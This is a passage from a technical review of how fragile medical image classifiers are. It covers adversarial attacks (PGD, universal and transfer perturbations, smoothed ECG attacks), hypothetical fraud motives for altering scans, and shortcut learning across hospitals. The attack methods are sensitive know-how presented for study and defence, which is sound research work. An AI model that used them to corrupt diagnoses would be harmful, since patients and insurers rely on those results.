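2. Fit sparse autoencoders to that layer from several random starts, and keep only the features that reappear. Check that the diagnosis stays the same when the network uses the reconstructed activity, and that attacks still work. In a CLIP image network, Stevinson and colleagues found that 89% to 99% of attacked images remained misclassified after this replacement.
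3. Compare robust accuracy under AutoAttack between networks with similar clean accuracy. If overlaps cause fragility, the networks with less overlap should withstand more attacks than the control group.
4. During an attack, restore the features that overlap with the lung edge to their original strengths, leaving the lung-edge feature itself as the attack left it. If this corrects the diagnosis more often than restoring the same number of non-overlapping features, the attack worked through interference.

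The penalty in the first step could also remove useful information. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, in which features overlap because they are related. Fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart often occur together in heart failure, so it may be useful for a network to store them in similar directions. Forcing them apart could lower clean accuracy, and researchers would then have to separate the benefit of reducing interference from the harm of losing a real medical relationship.

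## Whether medical classifiers are more fragile than others

The main theories of adversarial examples apply to both medical images and ordinary photographs. Under these theories, the degree of fragility could differ because hospitals often have less data, coarser labels and fainter signals, but none predicts that medical classifiers must be easier to fool. Several research groups have nevertheless reported that they are. Their attacks clearly show that medical classifiers are fragile, but the evidence that they are more fragile than others is much weaker.

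### The first attacks on medical images

Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues (2018) described *Generalizability vs. Robustness* as the first study of adversarial examples in medical imaging. They fine-tuned three networks pretrained on ImageNet to sort skin photographs into ten classes, using half of a collection of 1,300 images. They attacked each network with adversarial images made using separately trained networks. InceptionV4, a very deep network, and MobileNet, a compact one, had almost the same accuracy on unaltered images, at 81.0% and 80.0%. Averaged over the attacks, their accuracy fell to 63.3% and 56.4%.

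The team concluded that depth seems to help. But random noise alone lowered MobileNet's performance by about 15 percentage points and InceptionV4's by about 5, so the difference may largely reflect a general sensitivity to noise.

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, fine-tuned ResNet-50 to detect diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes), pneumothorax and melanoma, with clean accuracies of 91.0%, 94.9% and 87.6%. An attacker with full access to the models reduced all three accuracies to zero using PGD. When the attack was built on a separately trained ResNet-50 instead, accuracy was 0.01% for retinopathy, 15.1% for pneumothorax and 37.9% for melanoma. A visible patch designed to work anywhere on any image cut accuracy to 0.3% or less, while patches taken from real medical images left it between 67.5% and 92.1%.

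Much of their paper is about why anyone would do this. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on healthcare in 2016, and one estimate put medical fraud in 2011 as high as $272 billion. Some providers already record whichever diagnosis pays most. If insurers required an algorithm to confirm a diagnosis before they paid, people could change the payment by altering the image. A dermatologist could get harmless moles classified as cancer to justify surgery, an insurer could keep mild retinopathy from being detected, and a drug company could make tumours in a trial seem to shrink.

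These scenarios were hypothetical, but Finlayson and colleagues listed practical reasons to take them seriously:

- Hospitals take images in standard positions and exposures, so an attack need not survive changes of angle or lighting.
- Specialists disagree about borderline images, which makes tampering hard to prove.
- Developers tend to start from the same few pretrained networks.
- Hospitals replace their software slowly.

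The group restated the case in *Science* in 2019, and Wiedeman and Wang (2024) still cited it in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* as a reason to protect medical classifiers. But most of the argument is about motive and access, so it would be just as strong if medical networks were no more fragile than others.

### A heart tracing with the wrong diagnosis

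Attack studies usually assume that a small change to the input leaves the correct diagnosis unchanged. Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) asked clinicians to check this assumption in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*. They attacked a 13-layer network that classifies single-lead electrocardiogram (ECG) recordings as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythms or noise, with 88% accuracy.

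Ordinary PGD did not suit these signals, because it left square steps in the tracing that no heart produces. The team therefore searched for a rough change $\theta$ and smoothed it before adding it to the recording $x$:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\frac15\sum_{i=1}^{5}\theta * K_i .$$

Here $\theta * K_i$ replaces each value of $\theta$ with a weighted average of its neighbours in time, and the five sets of weights $K_i$ have different widths. An average cannot exceed the largest value that goes into it, so the smoothed change stays within the budget for $\theta$.

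The attack changed the diagnosis for 74% of the test recordings that the network had classified correctly. Two specialists compared 250 altered recordings with their originals and judged, on average, that 246.5 pairs belonged to the same class. They correctly identified the altered recording in a pair 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When ordinary PGD made the alterations under the same maximum-norm limit, they were right 95% of the time. The maximum norm is therefore a poor guide to what a cardiologist would notice.

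The experiment also gives some evidence against the idea that adversarial examples sit in rare, isolated pockets. The team added random noise to one altered recording 1,000 times, smoothed the result, and found that all 1,000 versions still fooled the network. This was a mild test because smoothing removes much of the noise, but the new versions would not have fooled the network if the altered recording had been an isolated point. The researchers suggested that people are harder to fool because they use coarse features, such as the time between heartbeats, which small changes barely affect.

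### The comparison behind the claim

The claim that medical classifiers are especially fragile comes mainly from Ma, Niu and colleagues' *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019). They fine-tuned ResNet-50 on the same three kinds of image that Finlayson and colleagues used, then attacked it by changing each pixel by no more than 1/255 of its range.

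| | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Skin images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 91.03% | 93.99% | 87.62% |
| Clean AUC | 81.91% | 61.25% | 78.74% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 1.15% | 1.90% | 29.98% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.43% |

Ma and colleagues wrote that attacks on photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet often need a perturbation of more than 8/255 to succeed this reliably. If so, attacks on medical images would need less than an eighth of that perturbation.

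But the figure for photographs came from targeted attacks, which have to produce one particular wrong answer, while the medical attacks were untargeted and could produce any wrong answer. This difference is large with 1,000 classes, as in ImageNet, but disappears with two, because there is only one wrong answer to produce. A fair comparison would use untargeted attacks on photographs, preferably with the same number of classes, since that number affected accuracy in the team's own results. With a budget of 0.3/255, accuracy under FGSM was 16.26% for two chest X-ray classes, 10.07% for three and 3.01% for four.

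Differences in image resolution also affect this comparison. In the tests by Crawford and colleagues, a standard CIFAR-10 network still classified 66.5% of photographs correctly at 1/255, which seems to support the claim, but the medical images were much larger. Each had 224 × 224 pixels in three colour channels, 49 times as many numbers as a CIFAR-10 photograph, so changing every number by 1/255 makes the L2 length of the change seven times as large. CIFAR-10 photographs would need a budget of 7/255 to allow a change of that length, and at 8/255 a standard CIFAR-10 network also scores 0.0%. Whether the limit per number or the L2 length is the fairer measure depends on how much independent detail the extra pixels contain, so comparing images of the same size would be better.

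The pixel scale adds another uncertainty, because Ma and colleagues rescaled pixel values to run from −1 to 1 and may have applied the budget on that scale. If so, 1/255 is half a grey level, and the matching CIFAR-10 budget would be 3.5/255. Saving the image in ordinary 8-bit format would then erase changes within their smallest budgets, because it rounds pixel values to whole grey levels.

The chest X-ray classifier was also weak. Its AUC was 61.25%, not far above chance, despite a clean accuracy of 93.99%. If the two classes had been the same size, an accuracy of 94% would have guaranteed an AUC of at least 88%. The test set must therefore have been unbalanced, and most of the network's accuracy probably came from predicting the common class. Finlayson and colleagues reported an AUC of 93.7% for the same diagnosis, and their classifier also fell to zero under PGD. This suggests that a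 poor AUC does not account for the fragility, although they used a larger budget.

For a like-for-like test, researchers would train the same network on a medical task and a photographic task, matching the number of classes and images, the resolution and the starting weights. They would then compare the smallest image change that fools each network when both have similar AUC on unaltered images. Large changes would not distinguish the two, because standard networks of both kinds score close to zero under them. Without such a test, the results of Ma and colleagues show that medical classifiers can fail when pixels change by about one grey level, but not that classifiers of photographs would do better.

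### Texture and oversized networks

Ma and colleagues offered two reasons why medical images might be easier to attack. One is their complex biological texture. They mapped which pixels most affected the loss and found that these covered a larger area in some medical images than in photographs. By the linear argument, an attacker can add up more small contributions when more pixels are influential. But the evidence is a few example images, and the researchers conceded that photographs can have complex textures too.

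They thought the size of the network mattered more. ResNet-50 was designed to distinguish 1,000 kinds of object, and its internal responses to medical images looked much simpler than its responses to photographs. They argued that such a large network is excessive for a simple task and ends up with a sharp loss, one that rises steeply when the image changes slightly. When they plotted the loss around individual images, it was steep for medical images and nearly flat for photographs.

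Saying that the loss is steep nearly restates the problem, since gradient attacks work by increasing the loss. Steepness can also mislead, because multiplying all of a network's scores by a constant greater than one makes the loss steeper without moving the decision boundary. Ma and colleagues used ResNet-50 throughout, so they could not tell whether a smaller network would have been safer.

Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022) did vary the network in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*. They trained four ResNets with 8 to 50 layers and CBR-LargeT, a plain network with five convolutional layers, on chest X-rays, skin images and OCT scans (cross-sections of the retina). All five had clean accuracies of 95% to 97.5%. The table gives their accuracy under PGD. The unit of $\varepsilon$ is probably one grey level, though the paper does not state it.

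| Standard training | Chest X-rays, ε = 1 | Skin images, ε = 0.1 | OCT scans, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBR-LargeT | 88.37% | 92.63% | 78.35% |
| ResNet-8 | 15.07% | 53.30% | 55.85% |
| ResNet-20 | 7.10% | 38.17% | 35.23% |
| ResNet-32 | 0.43% | 41.83% | 37.98% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.83% | 43.63% | 36.13% |

On the same chest X-rays, one network kept 88% accuracy and another less than 1%. This is strong evidence against the idea that medical images are fragile by nature. Texture could still contribute to the fragility, but only if some networks rely on it far more than others.

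The result is less clear as evidence about size, because CBR-LargeT differs from the ResNets in more than depth. It has no skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the next few layers, and it uses large 7 × 7 filters, which may average out fine texture. It also may not be the smallest network. Its published layout implies about 8.5 million weights, while an eight-layer ResNet of the narrow kind often used for small images has fewer than 100,000. Rodriguez and colleagues ranked the networks by complexity but did not report how many weights each had. Among the ResNets, which share a design, the 8-layer version was the most robust on all three datasets, but the 20-, 32- and 50-layer versions showed little consistent difference.

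The team also chose to tabulate results at the $\varepsilon$ where the most and least robust networks differed most, so the published figures favour a large gap. Each of the four ResNets has the same clean accuracy on skin images as on OCT scans, to two decimal places, which is probably a copying error. The team did not use AutoAttack, which would have helped rule out the possibility that CBR-LargeT seems robust only because PGD gets poor gradients from it.

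Adversarial training changed the ranking. The team applied it only to the ResNets. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD.

| Adversarial training | Chest X-rays, ε = 10 | Skin images, ε = 1 | OCT scans, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 | 94.01% / 82.14% | 88.14% / 82.37% | 78.12% / 47.28% |
| ResNet-20 | 88.27% / 74.05% | 89.56% / 74.49% | 71.01% / 62.56% |
| ResNet-32 | 84.92% / 72.96% | 88.02% / 80.01% | 62.77% / 57.06% |
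| ResNet-50 | 89.90% / 61.11% | 89.64% / 74.92% | 88.67% / 67.95% |

ResNet-8 was still the most robust on chest X-rays and skin images, but ResNet-50 was the most robust on OCT scans. This fits the direction of Bubeck and Sellke's model-size law, under which a smooth fit to a larger dataset requires more weights. The OCT dataset has 84,495 images and the chest X-ray dataset has 5,863, so for a network of fixed size, the law's lower limit on steepness is almost four times as high for the OCT scans. The poor performance of large networks after standard training does not contradict the law, because training may not find the smoother fit that extra weights make possible.

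Three datasets are too few to confirm this reading, and the results have other possible explanations. ResNet-50 had the best robust accuracy on OCT scans partly because it had by far the best clean accuracy. Under attack it kept 77% of that accuracy, while ResNet-32 kept 91%. The team also tested the chest networks at more than three times the budget used in their training, but the OCT networks at less than half. They advised hospitals that cannot defend against attacks to choose the smallest network that performs adequately. This is a reasonable starting point, but MobileNet was compact and did worst in Paschali's comparison, so a hospital would learn more by testing attacks on the networks it is considering.

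### Shared starting weights and shared data

An attacker without access to the hospital's network has to build the attack on a substitute network. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, studied what makes a substitute effective. They trained two architectures, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and slides of lymph node tissue. Some networks started from ImageNet weights and others from random ones. The attack could change each pixel by at most 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 2.6 grey levels. The table gives the target network's AUC when the substitute shares its architecture and training data.

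| Target's starting weights | Substitute's starting weights | Retina | Chest | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | No attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Random | No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Random | Random | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet | Random | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Random | ImageNet | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

On retinal photographs, attacks between two pretrained networks were highly effective. The pretrained target was harder to fool when the attacker's substitute started from random weights, and its AUC was still 0.80. Two pretrained networks made the attack easier because they started from the same ImageNet weights and probably kept some of the same features. On lymph node slides, where pretraining had not improved clean performance, the effect was reversed.

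The damage depended on the pattern of the changes, not just their size. As a control, Bortsova and colleagues shuffled each perturbation's values among the pixels. The shuffled perturbations lowered the average AUC by at most 0.01 at the same budget.

Attacks also work better when the substitute network is trained on the same data as the target. They became substantially weaker when the team trained the substitute on a different half of the same collection. Halving the substitute's data weakened them further for retinal photographs and chest X-rays. Bortsova and colleagues advised developers of security-critical systems not to rely only on standard networks and public data. Keeping data private makes an attack harder to build but does not move the decision boundary further from the images, so the protection disappears if the attacker obtains the network itself.

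Pretraining cannot be the whole reason medical classifiers are fragile. Rodriguez and colleagues trained all their networks from random weights, and ResNet-50 still fell below 1% on chest X-rays.

Shared weaknesses also limit the benefit of combining several networks. Wiedeman and Wang tried to make the networks in a group of ECG classifiers differ from one another. One method penalised correlations between the features of different networks, and another gave each network a different range of frequencies from the signal. On the single-lead recordings that Han, Hu and colleagues had used, combining the two methods made the group better at flagging its own likely errors under strong attacks. Adversarial training also improved robustness, but on a second collection, with 12 leads and nine classes, it considerably reduced accuracy on unaltered recordings.

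### One change for many patients

The attacks by Ma and colleagues compute a new change for every image. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, looked for a single change $\rho$ that works on most images. Their algorithm starts from zero, goes through the training images in random order, adds a small FGSM step for each, and keeps the total within a set size. They measured success by the fooling rate, the share of images for which the network's answer $C$ changes:

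$$R_f=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf 1\big[C(x_i)\neq C(x_i+\rho)\big].$$

Adding the same perturbation to every image changed Inception V3's classification of 92.2% of skin images, 81.7% of chest X-rays and 70.2% of OCT scans. Random perturbations with the same L2 norm changed 14.1%, 2.4% and 1.0%, respectively. For the skin images and chest X-rays, the perturbation's L2 norm was 4% of an average image's. For the X-rays, that is about five grey levels per pixel, much more than Ma and colleagues needed when they computed a separate perturbation for each image.

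The linear argument would predict a universal change if the gradient points in similar directions for many X-rays, and the proof by Frei and colleagues also produces one. Standard positioning could make the gradients for medical images more alike than those for photographs, but Hirano and colleagues did not compare the two.

Six other architectures were also vulnerable. The change made VGG16 and VGG19 put nearly every chest X-ray into one class. Their fooling rates were only about 50% because half the test X-rays already belonged to that class and so kept the same classification. The changes did not transfer well between architectures. One built on Inception V3 fooled the others on about 45% of skin images, 10% of chest X-rays and 2% of OCT scans.

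The team then retrained Inception V3 on images altered by universal changes and attacked it again. After five rounds, the fooling rate had fallen from 70.2% to 13.1% on OCT scans, but only from 92.2% to 82.1% on skin images. Test accuracy did not fall. This retraining was much weaker than the usual form of adversarial training because it used only ten changes per round instead of finding the worst change for each image.

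An attacker may not need medical images. In *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* (Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto, 2022), the same group built universal changes from 100,000 everyday photographs. These changes fooled a pretrained Inception V3 network on about 80% of skin images and 50% of chest X-rays. Keeping patient images secret was therefore not enough to prevent the attack, although the attacker still needed access to the network's gradients.

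To test whether pretraining was responsible, Minagi and colleagues trained Inception V3 from random weights and allowed changes twice as large. Changes built from photographs had fooling rates of 50.0% for skin images and 22.2% for chest X-rays. Even a change built from the chest X-rays themselves reached only 45.9%, whereas one half that size had reached 81.7% on the pretrained network. The two networks had almost the same accuracy on clean chest X-rays (97.8% and 97.6%). For universal changes, pretraining therefore seems to weaken a network directly as well as helping an attacker imitate it. On OCT scans, however, changes built from photographs did as well as changes built from real scans, with fooling rates of about 75%, although the network had never seen a photograph.

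### Easy to attack, easy to detect

Ma and colleagues also found that attacks on their medical classifiers were easy to detect. One detector measured how closely the network's output for an image resembled its outputs for training images of the predicted class. It separated altered from unaltered images with an AUC above 99% in every test. They reported that such detectors often score below 80% on photographs against some attacks. Their explanation is that a medical image activates only a small part of the network's deep layers, so a disturbance spread over the whole image stands out.

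A simpler reason may be that PGD keeps raising the loss after the answer has changed. If the answer changes very easily, most of the budget goes into pushing the image far beyond the boundary. Finlayson's altered images show signs of this, since the networks gave their wrong answers with an average confidence of 100%. An attacker who stopped sooner, or who took the detector into account, could leave fewer traces. *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging* (Levy, Amit and colleagues, 2022) later showed that attackers who know about such detectors can evade them and still fool the classifier.

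### What carries over to newer models

The basic finding has held up. Standard networks also collapsed in the 2026 MedMNIST tests by Mouton and colleagues, which used tiny images, so the collapse does not depend on high resolution.

The findings about size and pretraining are less certain for current systems, because they come from convolutional networks trained for one task at a time. Medical vision-language models are trained like CLIP, but on medical images and text such as radiology reports. CLIP has adversarial examples, so we have no reason to assume that this kind of training removes them. But a five-layer network and a ResNet-50 gave opposite results on the same X-rays, and neither is a good guide to how a much larger model would behave.

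Bortsova's results suggest a more specific risk when many hospitals build small classifiers on the same public encoder. An attacker can download that encoder and start with a close copy of most of each hospital's network. Pretraining on X-rays instead of photographs would not remove this advantage if everyone used the same weights. Researchers could measure the advantage by building one set of pneumothorax classifiers on a single encoder and another set on different encoders, then comparing how well attacks transfer within each set.

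## Failures without an attacker: shortcuts, hidden subgroups and new hospitals

Most hospitals that use a diagnostic network will never face an attacker, but nearly all will use it on images its developers did not collect. *Toward universal representations of the living* (Vallée, 2026) cites a review in which the AUC of radiology networks commonly fell by 0.05 to 0.15 on data from elsewhere. Vallée gives three possible reasons, which each need a different remedy: the network learned shortcuts, the disease is more or less common in the new setting, or the new hospital labels images differently.

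### What can differ between two hospitals

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) describes several types of distribution shift. Let $X$ be the image, $Y$ the diagnosis and $Z$ the patient's actual anatomy.

- Population shift: the patients differ, for example in age.
- Prevalence shift: a different share of patients has the disease.
- Acquisition shift: other scanners or settings turn the same anatomy into a different image, so $P(X\mid Z)$ changes.
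- Annotation shift: the same image would get a different label, so $P(Y\mid X)$ changes.
- Manifestation shift: the disease affects the body differently, so $P(Z\mid Y)$ changes.

Several shifts usually occur together. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (2025) reports that 36 of 78 masses in the original hospital's test set were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at a second site and 447 of 449 at a third. The patients were also younger at the second site and older at the third. The third site had only two benign masses, too few to measure the rate of false alarms.

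### A change in prevalence alone

Suppose a classifier detects 90% of pneumothoraces and clears 90% of patients without one. Among 1,000 patients at a hospital where 10% have a pneumothorax, it flags 90 of the 100 cases and 90 of the 900 other patients, so half of its positive results are correct. Among 1,000 patients at a hospital where the prevalence is 1%, the same classifier flags 9 of the 10 cases and 99 of the 990 other patients, so only 9 of its 108 positive results, or 8.3%, are correct.

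If the X-rays within each class look the same at both hospitals, simple arithmetic corrects the network's probabilities. When the prevalence changes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, a probability $p$ becomes $p'$, where

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)} .$$

If prevalence falls from 10% to 1%, the last factor is 1/11, so a probability of 50% becomes 8.3%. The AUC stays the same because it compares one patient with the disease to one without.

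The condition may not hold. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (2024) points out that the underlying difference between sites is how common each cause of a disease is. If most pneumothoraces at one hospital follow road accidents and most at another follow chronic lung disease, the X-rays will differ too.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested it both there and at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. At the NIH, 1.2% of X-rays had the label "pneumonia", compared with 34.2% at Mount Sinai. At each site they set the cut-off to catch 95% of cases. Only 1.5% of positive results were correct at the NIH and 40.1% at Mount Sinai, even though the network ranked X-rays less well at Mount Sinai (an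 AUC of 0.695, against 0.750 at the NIH).

Part of that difference in prevalence came from how the X-rays were labelled. At Mount Sinai, the labelling software counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Rescaling the probabilities would make the network match this looser definition but would not make the diagnoses more accurate. Correcting an annotation shift may require experts to relabel images.

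### How a network learns a shortcut

Doctors treat many pneumothoraces with a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out. Suppose a drain appears in 80% of a hospital's X-rays with a pneumothorax and 5% of those without. A program that detected only drains would have an AUC of 0.875 for pneumothorax.

Nothing in gradient descent prevents the network from using this cue. With the cross-entropy loss, an X-ray of a pneumothorax pushes the network's score up in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network currently gives the disease. At the start of training, $p$ is about 0.5. If the training set has equal numbers of both classes, the probability of a pneumothorax given a drain is 94%. Once the network has learned this, the push from each pneumothorax X-ray with a drain drops from 0.5 to 0.06, so the network now learns little about the lung edge from four-fifths of the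 pneumothorax cases. Simplicity bias makes the problem worse, because a bright tube is easier to detect than a faint line. A test set from the same hospital contains the same drains, so the shortcut raises the test score.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues wanted to know how much networks used such cues. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai and Indiana University, and trained a DenseNet-121, a common convolutional network. When they trained it on X-rays from one system and tested it on X-rays from the other two, it did significantly worse on the outside X-rays in two of four comparisons.

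A network trained on X-rays from both the NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones. It did better on the combined set because the hospital an X-ray came from helped predict its label. Ranking the combined X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

To test this explanation, the team built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Overall prevalence was 5% in every set, and only the split of positive cases between the hospitals changed.

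| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new X-rays from both | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network did better on X-rays from the same two hospitals as the link between hospital and diagnosis grew stronger. This is strong evidence that the link caused the improvement, since the team changed little besides the division of cases. The fall at Indiana is less certain, because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia and the confidence intervals for the top row (0.552 to 0.730) and the balanced row (0.645 to 0.819) overlap.

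A network trained to recognise the hospital correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. Metal markers that show the patient's left or right side helped but were not necessary. On average, 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the NIH with 95% certainty. Training at a single hospital does not remove the problem. Another network identified without error whether a Mount Sinai X-ray came from the wards or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed.

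### COVID-19 and the limits of external testing

Early in the pandemic, several groups trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this approach by combining 408 positive X-rays, many cropped from journal figures, with 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. On X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, their networks lost half their predictive performance. Networks trained on the Spanish data also did poorly elsewhere, which surprised the researchers because both classes in that dataset came from one region.

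They then checked other explanations. The gap was just as large for simpler networks. It was also just as large when the Spanish test X-rays were relabelled as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so the difference in labelling was not responsible.

DeGrave and colleagues found direct support for the shortcut explanation by swapping the left-right markers between one COVID-negative and one COVID-positive X-ray. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative X-ray and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. When they swapped random patches of the same size instead, at most four of 1,000 had a larger effect.

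External tests can miss shortcuts that exist at both the training hospital and the new one. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, at a new hospital. If either is related to COVID-19 at both hospitals, using it would improve the external score. They therefore concluded that signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance.

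Better data collection helps prevent shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) found that image sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, a dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The tests covered only two kinds of cue, so those three datasets could still contain other shortcuts.

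### Hidden subgroups

An average can also hide failures within one hospital. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) used "hidden stratification" to mean that one label covers several distinct groups of patients without labelling them separately. They expected networks to do worse on groups that are rare, badly labelled or visually subtle, or that lack a shortcut most other cases have.

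A radiologist on the team labelled chest drains in the test set of ChestX-ray14, the NIH's public collection. Of the X-rays with a pneumothorax, 80% showed a drain. A network had an overall AUC of 0.87, about the same as the imaginary program that looks only for drains. Its AUC was 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on those without. These figures are not quite consistent, because measuring both groups against the same negative X-rays would give an overall AUC of 0.91. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but the lower score on cases without a drain is worrying because these are the patients who still need treatment.

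Networks had similar trouble with rare or subtle cases, even without an obvious shortcut. A hip-fracture network with an AUC of 0.994 detected 98.1% of 643 fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. Subtle fractures were 6% of the total but about a third of those missed. On limb X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal", the AUC was 0.98 for metal implants but 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. The original labels had marked that disease as abnormal only 60% of the time.

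Finding such groups usually takes a specialist's time. To save that time, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered X-rays by the network's internal responses. For pneumothorax, 17% of X-rays in the cluster with the most errors had drains, compared with 84% in the cluster with the fewest. The method did not usefully separate the groups of limb X-rays. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that clustering can fail in this way because training encourages a network to discard differences that are irrelevant to the label, so its internal responses may not show them. Hospital records are an incomplete substitute. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that failures do not always follow the categories that developers have on file.

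### Equal test scores, different behaviour

In Zech's unbalanced training sets, using the hospital as a cue improved the test score, so any network trained to maximise that score would tend to do so. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) described a different problem. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many networks that score equally well on test data but behave differently elsewhere. Some of those networks may be safe to use, but there is no way to tell which from the test score.

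They illustrated this with an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at the rate $\beta-1/D$, where $\beta$ is the daily transmission rate and $D$ is how many days a person stays infectious. A transmission rate of 0.5 with 5 infectious days gives growth of 0.3 per day, and so does a transmission rate of 0.4 with 10 days. Both fit the early case counts equally well, but at the peak, 23% of people are infected in the first epidemic and 40% in the second.

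The team found a similar ambiguity in diagnostic networks. They trained ten networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, changing only the random starting values for fine-tuning. The networks' AUCs varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set. The new-camera set had only 287 images, but sampling error alone was unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007). In a similar test on skin photographs, accuracy varied more than expected by chance for one of the four skin types examined (p = 0.03), which is weak evidence after four comparisons.

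The effect was clearest on photographs of everyday objects. The accuracy of 50 copies of ResNet-50 trained from different random seeds had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test images and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. A hospital that tests one copy on a new scanner therefore learns little about how another copy will behave, even if both were trained with the same code and data.

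### Hiding the lungs

A network that diagnoses lung disease from the lungs should fail when they are hidden. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mask of Truth* with 93,203 X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. They trained and tested networks on X-rays in which black rectangles covered the lungs, and the AUC was at least 0.74 for each of five findings. A simple classifier that used only birth year, sex and the direction of the beam had AUCs between 0.60 and 0.77. A radiology resident looked at masked X-rays containing 35 examples of the findings and recognised two.

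Networks trained on whole X-rays did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible. This doesn't prove that most of their accuracy came from shortcuts, because some real signs, such as an enlarged heart, can lie outside the lung outline, and these networks had not been trained on X-rays with large black areas. The masked-training result is stronger evidence because those networks had learned from masked images. It shows that the area outside the lungs contains information about the label, but not how much a normally trained network uses it.

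Retinal photographs showed how a shortcut can pass this test. Doctors diagnose glaucoma partly from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Networks had an AUC of 0.78 when they saw only the disc and between 0.44 and 0.58 when it was hidden, as one would hope. But when Sourget and colleagues slightly enlarged the visible area only in the glaucoma images, the AUC rose to 1.0. The networks were apparently using the size of the disc, which is not by itself a sign of glaucoma.

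### Editing one finding at a time

A more precise test adds a disease to an X-ray and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) built an editor that does this from a written instruction. A radiologist and a radiology resident judged 93% of 800 edited X-rays realistic. Six of the eight findings tested appeared in 89% to 99% of the X-rays meant to show them.

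The team then added one finding at a time to X-rays that had none and recorded existing networks' predictions for the other findings. All the networks reacted to findings that should have been irrelevant. For instance, adding a lung mass raised the predictions of Ark+, a large chest X-ray model, for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. The networks had probably learned that patients with one abnormality often have others.

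Some of these reactions may have been correct, because the editor also enlarged the heart in 35% to 50% of X-rays when asked for most other findings, and in 92% when asked for fluid in the lungs. Even without such a change, fluid in the lungs makes heart disease more likely, and doctors use this relationship too. It is harder to justify a network becoming more confident of a hernia when the only change is fluid in the lungs.

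Cooke and colleagues also trained a network on a mixture of real and edited NIH X-rays. For the five findings recorded at another US hospital, its AUC there was 1 to 6 points higher than that of an existing network trained only on NIH X-rays. On PadChest, its AUC was higher for five of six findings and slightly lower for lung masses. However, the editor's image generator was trained on X-rays from a different hospital, so the edited images may have helped partly by adding information from those X-rays. The new network also tended to miss a second finding when an X-ray showed more than one, because each edit had added only one finding.

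Automatic tools that search for shortcuts need checking too. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 detection methods and found that three always reported a shortcut in artificial data that had none.

### Rare anatomy

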